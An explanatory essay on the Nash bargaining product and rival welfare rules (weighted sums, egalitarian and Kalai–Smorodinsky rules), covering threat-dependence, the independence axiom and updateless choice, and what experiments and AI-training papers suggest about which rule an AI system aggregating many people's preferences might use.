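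Baccelli (2022) explains in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that if utilities have a fixed zero and are all positive, some rules meet all of Arrow's other conditions without a common unit. Under further technical assumptions, all of these rules raise each person's utility to some positive power and multiply the results. The Nash product is the version that uses the same power for everyone's utility. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura had derived a Nash product for whole societies in 1979, measuring gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everybody.

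But the ranking now depends on the zero. Suppose the disagreement outcome becomes worse for Ana by 4 units, so that her gains are 10 from x and 6 from y. The products are now 10 × 1 = 10 and 6 × 2 = 12, so y ranks above x, although neither person has changed their mind about x or y. Arrow's last condition was meant to prevent a third outcome from affecting the ranking in this way. Nash's rule satisfies the condition only if we count the zero as part of what we know about each person's utility for x and y.

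Ng (1981), in *On the Acceptable Form of Social Welfare Functions*, raised a different objection, that a barely noticeable change for someone near zero can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, raising Ana's gain from 0.001 to 0.003 justifies cutting Ben's from 100 to 40, since the product rises from 0.1 to 0.12. A defender of Nash's rule can reply that calling Ana's change small and Ben's large assumes a comparison between them that nobody has justified. That reply is weaker if Ana could have gained 100 from some other option, because then her change is tiny compared with what she could have gained.

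### Where the sum and equality agree

Nash's proof also connects his rule to two of its rivals, the unweighted sum and the egalitarian rule. On the rescaled graph, no point has gains that add up to more than 2, so (1, 1) has the largest total. It is also the egalitarian choice, because raising both gains above 1 would bring their total above 2. The gains can therefore always be rescaled so that Nash's point is a best choice under both rules.

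This also holds for n people, and so does the converse. Suppose that on some scale an option gives everyone a gain of 1 and no option has a total gain above n. Then no option has an average gain above 1, and positive numbers whose average is at most 1 cannot have a product above 1. The option that gives everyone 1 has a product of 1, so it must be Nash's choice.

Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1969 that a bargain is acceptable only if some scale for people's utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. Menahem Yaari explored the connection between the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules in 1981. The idea reappeared in writing on AI alignment in 2022 as an argument for Nash's rule. A designer may want both the largest total utility and equality, but not know how to put people's utilities on a common scale. If the designer can set a zero point for each person, Nash's rule gives a scale on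 which the two ideals don't conflict.

Rescaling everyone's gain to 1 is the same as giving each person a weight of 1 divided by their gain. In Nash's division of the nine goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5. The ball is then worth 2/12, or 0.17, to Bill and 1/5, or 0.2, to Jack, so Jack gets it. Comparing weighted values in this way also gives the other eight goods to the same people as Nash's rule does, with no ties.

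Ana and Ben gain 5 and 1 from the equal split of the ten hours, so their weights are 1/5 and 1. An hour then adds 0.2 to the weighted sum whoever gets it, and every division of the hours has the same total. The weighted sum therefore allows the equal split, but it also allows giving all ten hours to Ana. This happens whenever the edge of the feasible set is straight around Nash's point, so the fairness that makes the equal split attractive cannot come from the weighted sum.

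The weights also can't be used to find Nash's choice, because nobody can calculate them until that choice is known. They change whenever the available gains change, whereas Harsanyi's weights stay fixed. Ranking options by their Nash products violates the independence axiom, since a coin toss between two options that each have a product of zero can have a positive product.

### Threats and the disagreement point

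If the disagreement point matters this much, people have a reason to move it. Suppose Ana and Ben have a dollar to divide and will lose it if they can't agree. Nash's rule gives them 50 cents each. Now suppose Ben can also destroy $20 of Ana's money, at no cost to himself, if the talks fail. Ana's disagreement utility falls to −20. If she gets a dollars, the product is

(a + 20) × (1 − a)

This is largest when a is 0, so Ben gets the whole dollar. Ana's gain counts as $20 because she still has her money. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives nearly the same result. Ana's largest possible gain is $21 and Ben's is $1, so giving each the same fraction of their largest gain leaves Ben with about 95 cents. The egalitarian rule also gives him the whole dollar. A sum with fixed weights ignores the disagreement point, so Ben's threat would gain him nothing.

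If Ana could also pay Ben out of her own pocket, she would be worse off. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor considers a rule that splits the surplus evenly after each side has chosen its fallback, knowing that the choice will affect the bargain. If one side acquires a way to do harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. The rule therefore rewards people for developing more harmful threats, even if nobody ever carries them out. An AI system that divided benefits this way would favor the powerful and give little to animals, which can do humans far less harm than humans can do to them.

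One reply is to choose a disagreement point that threats cannot easily change. For an AI that serves many users, the fallback could be to pick one person at random and do whatever that person likes best. Bill and Jack would then each have an even chance of getting all nine goods, worth an average of 17 to Bill and 8 to Jack. Nash's rule gives the same division from this fallback as from the original one. Ben's ability to destroy Ana's money would also give him no advantage, provided he doesn't use it when he is picked. But a person whose favorite outcome is someone else's misery would still lower the victim's fallback.

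Diffractor suggests counting only fallbacks that both sides would really carry out. If talks failed, each side's action would have to be its best response to the other's, so a threat that Ben would regret carrying out doesn't count. This excludes destroying Ana's $20 if doing so costs Ben even a cent. If it costs him nothing, he has no reason to hold back, and the test doesn't clearly exclude it. Ben could also try to get around the test by claiming to enjoy destroying things, or even by training himself to enjoy it. Diffractor acknowledges that many fallbacks usually pass the test and that it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond two parties.

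Diffractor argues that making threats unprofitable in general requires giving up the natural assumption that having more possible actions never leaves anyone with less. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that they take turns swerving.

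A later proposal by the same writer, the ROSE value, takes this approach. It applies first to games in which the players can pay each other. Giving each player a button that destroys some of the others' utility doesn't change anyone's payoff. The method is roughly like never letting an opponent get more than you consider fair. It extends to games without money, where it doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility and mostly doesn't depend on the disagreement point.

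Some games have several ROSE points, though, so the players may have to bargain again over which one to use. Certain conditional threats also still work. Resisting threats can also lead to results that look unfair. One critic calculates that if a baker has already made a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away, the ROSE value sets the price at about one cent, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. To cover the cost, the baker would have to agree on a price with the customer before baking.

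## Which rule should an AI use? Arguments and experiments

People who write about AI alignment disagree about whether Nash's rule is disqualified by its violation of the independence axiom. The case against the rule starts from Harsanyi's theorem. In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, Mennen argued that an AI with any utility function other than a weighted sum can make a choice that everyone rejects.

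This can happen when an AI penalizes inequality. Suppose Ana and Ben face three options, which give them utilities of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. The AI scores each outcome as the sum of their utilities minus the difference between them, so the options score 0, 0 and 8. A coin toss between the first two would give each person an expected utility of 5, which both prefer to a certain 4. But the toss has an expected score of 0, because both possible results score 0, so the AI picks the third option. It would make the same mistake if its utility function were the product of the two people's utilities.

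Nash's own rule avoids the mistake because it multiplies expected utilities. The coin toss has a product of 5 × 5 = 25, and the third option has 16. But the rule also ranks the toss above both of its possible results. No utility function can do this, because the toss's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its two results, and an average cannot exceed both. Mennen's argument therefore counts against Nash's rule only if an AI has to satisfy the expected utility axioms.

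### Two agents who want a coin toss

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, objected with an example. One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same preference for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would rather hand control to a joint AI that tosses a fair coin between paperclips and staples, since that gives each an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Neither would accept an AI certain to make the other's preferred object.

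A weighted sum cannot reproduce this preference for the toss. If the AI makes paperclips with probability p, the sum is w₁p + w₂(1 − p), which is never more than the larger weight. With unequal weights, the AI prefers the sure outcome with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between the toss and either sure outcome, and it would always make staples if paperclips were even slightly harder to make.

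Some commenters had little sympathy for agents with such all-or-nothing goals. One objected that a promise to leave nobody worse off would protect a kidnapper, who loses when the victim goes free. The reply was that people who expect to lose from an AI project have a reason to shut it down, whether or not they deserve protection.

Another answer keeps the axioms by having the agents toss the coin first and then build an AI that wants only paperclips or only staples. That AI has an ordinary utility function, and both agents get the even chance they wanted. The same method can reach any point on the upper right edge of the feasible set. The reply was that the agents still have to choose the 50/50 odds themselves, and no expected utility maximizer could share the preference behind that choice. Both sides seem right. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to refuse a coin toss when people set up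 an AI, and Nash's rule is one way to choose the odds. But the finished AI pursues only one agent's goal, so the fairness has to come entirely from the toss.

Economists have had a similar argument about arbitrators. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both rank a fair coin toss above giving the item outright to either person, so Peitler concludes that neither rule is rational in the expected utility sense.

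Peitler thinks the coin toss appeals to us for reasons that don't conflict with the axioms. People may mind losing less if they had a fair chance, but then the toss changes how they feel about the result, which it can do only if they know about it. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favoring a friend. Peitler sets this last reason aside by assuming the arbitrator is unbiased, but the public can't safely assume that about an AI system that a company has trained.

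Peitler's alternative is a form of relative utilitarianism that sets each person's 0 at their disagreement utility instead of their worst option. In the ten-hour example, it allows both an equal split and giving Ana everything, as does the weighted sum that takes its weights from Nash's choice.

### Sticking to the plan

The writer who revived Nash's rule for AI alignment in 2022 rejects the independence axiom outright, using the example of a married couple who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. The original example has no numbers, but these fit it:

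| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, the couple would choose Boston, whose product is 8, compared with 3 for Atlanta. But they are making a plan before they know about the job. If they fall back on Boston, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the product is 17.6. If they fall back on Atlanta, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, so the product is 18.04. Because Bob does so well if the job comes through, the plan gives Alice her preferred city if it doesn't. The chance of California has reversed the couple's preference between the other two cities, which violates the independence axiom.

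The standard objection is that such a couple can lose money for nothing. Suppose Boston is their current fallback. Before they hear about the job, they would pay a penny to change the fallback to Atlanta. If Bob doesn't get the job, only two cities remain, so they prefer Boston again and would pay another penny to change back.

This works only if the couple reconsiders. *On The Independence Axiom*, which argues for dropping the axiom, discusses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that people must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and choose by looking only at what is still possible. The couple can keep carrying out their plans but stop looking only at what is still possible. They then move to Atlanta because it was part of the best overall plan, and nobody can sell them the switch back to Boston. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute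 choice. Alignment writers call a similar approach updateless, because it judges each action as part of a plan made before the news arrived.

Critics thought this was hard on Bob, who has to live in the world where he didn't get the job. One suggested that the couple move to Boston and Bob compensate Alice, which could leave both better off. The example's author agreed that if Alice and Bob could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities weighted by that rate, but in the example they can't.

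Critics also said that Nash's rule is a procedure for making decisions, not a preference. A procedure can be useful even if it is inconsistent, but being useful doesn't make it a rival account of rational preference. The author responded by asking why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not.

What the system would have to do matters more to a designer than the label. A couple can remember what they agreed, but a public AI system using the Nash product would have to give some people less today because they once had good prospects that came to nothing, and many of them would never have heard of those prospects. A system using a weighted sum wouldn't have to do this, because its choice between Atlanta and Boston doesn't depend on what might have happened in California.

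### One choice at a time

An AI could avoid this awkwardness by applying the product separately to each decision, but then it can choose what everyone rejects. An example from the discussion of Mennen's post, originally raised against the egalitarian rule, shows why. Ana values outcomes A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and Ben values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C.

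The product is 1 for B and 0 for both A and C. If the AI applies the product to sure outcomes in each choice, it always picks B, and Ana and Ben each get 1. If it instead applies the product once, to its whole policy, it picks A from the first pair and C from the second. This gives each person an even chance of 4 or nothing, so each expects 2, and the product is 4, the highest of any policy. Both people would prefer this policy to always picking B if they didn't yet know which choice would come up.

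Allowing lotteries within each choice closes only part of the gap. For the first pair, the best lottery under Nash's rule picks A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, which is worth 2/3 to Ana and 2 to Ben. These values are swapped for the second pair, so each person expects 4/3 overall.

An equally weighted sum picks A from the first pair and C from the second, whether the AI applies it once to the whole policy or separately to each choice. The product does as well only if the AI applies it to the whole policy, and the AI must again stick to that policy afterwards. If the first pair comes up, that means choosing A, which gives Ana nothing, even though B would have given her something.

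### What people choose

Much of this dispute rests on what seems fair to the person writing. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked members of the public in the United States instead. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". The proposals cut waiting days, travel time or the price of a visit, or added years of life.

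In one scenario, a proposal cuts the price of a visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third, and another cuts it by $51 for all three. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

Some participants saw only text. Others also saw a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, or both. The table shows how many answers matched each rule when the two rules led to different answers, and how many matched both when the rules led to the same one.

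| Charts | Product | Sum | Both rules, when they agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 | 56 of 132 |
| Area | 165 of 216 | 26 of 216 | 97 of 132 |
| Volume | 145 of 216 | 38 of 216 | 85 of 132 |
| Area and volume | 158 of 216 | 24 of 216 | 100 of 132 |

Participants preferred the product to the sum in every condition, and by the widest margin when they saw the chart that should have helped the sum. The result without charts is less convincing, because when both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of answers matched it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many participants probably found the numbers confusing or used some other rule. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the product to the egalitarian rule and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

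But dollars and days are not utilities. If the first $50 off a bill matters more than the next $50, someone who adds utilities can also prefer the equal proposal. For example, if utility is the square root of the dollars saved, total utility is 21.4 for the equal proposal and 21.1 for the unequal one. If utility is the logarithm of the dollars, the sum of utilities always gives the same ranking as the product of the dollars. The participants may therefore have favored a sum of utilities.

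The product rule's result also depends on the starting point from which gains are measured. Moore and colleagues measured gains from zero savings. If everyone's price would rise by $100 without an agreement, the gains would be $201, $201 and $101 under the unequal proposal and $151 each under the equal one. The unequal proposal would then have the larger product.

The rules disagree far more often in some datasets than in others. Moore and colleagues found that they disagreed in 17% of scenarios with random numbers from 1 to 101, and in 15% of nearly 99,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of the values at stake in everyday dilemmas. In Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas for self-driving cars, the rules disagreed in 0.7% of cases. These are rough estimates, because they depend on how one turns the data into utilities.

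Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then a leading language model. It favored the product even more than people did, but in some conditions where the rules agreed, its choices were no better than chance. Current models are several generations newer, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### The rules in AI training and testing

Recent papers on training AI systems cite Harsanyi's theorem to support the sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) combines the theorem with a requirement to treat users symmetrically and concludes that a system should add up their utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it to justify a weighted sum. Neither argument settles how to put different people's utilities on one scale.

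Maximizing total welfare can leave some people badly off. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people over language-model responses. The model with the highest total welfare left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum removed the harm but lowered average welfare. The guarantee is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. A designer can therefore protect these people with a weighted sum, but the weights then depend on the available options, as they do when a weighted sum reproduces Nash's choice.

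The product and the egalitarian rule need more information than developers usually collect. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The two responses have equal sums, but the first has a higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A single comparison from each rater isn't enough to determine which response has the higher product, because it doesn't measure how strong anyone's preference is. Under certain assumptions about preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough.

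The training method called Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The method looks for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with those of any rival model.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show how to train on the Nash product itself. Their method records which group each rater belongs to, estimates a separate reward function for each group, and searches for the policy with the largest product of the groups' average rewards. Each average covers all prompts, so the product applies to the whole policy. In their example, half the population values three options at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooling the two groups' comparisons hides any difference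 between the options. The product and the egalitarian rule both select the second option, while the sum is the same for all three.

Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound on learning errors for the product, the sum and the minimum, so their theory gives no reason to think any of the three is harder to learn than the others. But unlike with the other two, adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy the product favors. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so the method has to add such a constant to keep every reward positive. Rewards of 9 and 1 have a smaller product than rewards of 4 and 4 (9 versus 16), but adding 10 to each reward makes their product larger (19 × 11 = 209 versus 14 × 14 = 196). The larger the constant, the more closely the product follows the sum. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help choose the constant, because it cancels out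 of every comparison.

The most direct test of the rules on a language model showed no clear difference between them. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that small groups with different political opinions could endorse. A second model predicted how much each member would agree with each of 16 drafts, and the researchers used a welfare rule to pick one based on those predictions. Changing the rule made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest level of agreement, perhaps because the same drafts tended to win under every rule.

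Other experiments don't directly test the product against the sum, though their results seem to favor the product. In a simulation with 24 groups, Zhong and colleagues found that a policy trained on the product beat one trained on pooled ratings, even when they scored the two policies by the sum or the minimum. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that learning several reward functions for simulated robots, instead of a single one from pooled preferences, improved all three measures. Both results support keeping track of who disagrees, whichever rule then combines the preferences.

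*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in 1,535 two-player scenarios, including arms races. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product identified the same best outcomes in 90% of them. All the exceptions were versions of Chicken, in which the total is often the same whether one driver swerves or both do, while the other two measures favor both swerving. This agreement is weak evidence about systems that serve a varied public, because the study used only symmetric games, in which the two players are in the same position.

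The rules can differ much more when AI agents share a resource. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that in one simulated game, the learning method with the best total collected 1,405 apples, while the one with the best Nash welfare, a measure based on the product, collected 1,353. The second method collected about 4% fewer apples but divided them far more evenly, with a Nash welfare of 270 compared with 65 for the first. In another simulated game, with seven agents, Nash welfare favored a setting that reached 72% of the best possible result over a more productive one that left the poorest agent with a loss.

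In a third game, the agents that Nash welfare favored became equal by producing less. A small, even harvest can have a larger product than a big, uneven one. For example, if two agents get 5 apples each, the product is 25. If one gets 20 and the other gets 1, the product is 20, even though they harvested 21 apples instead of 10.
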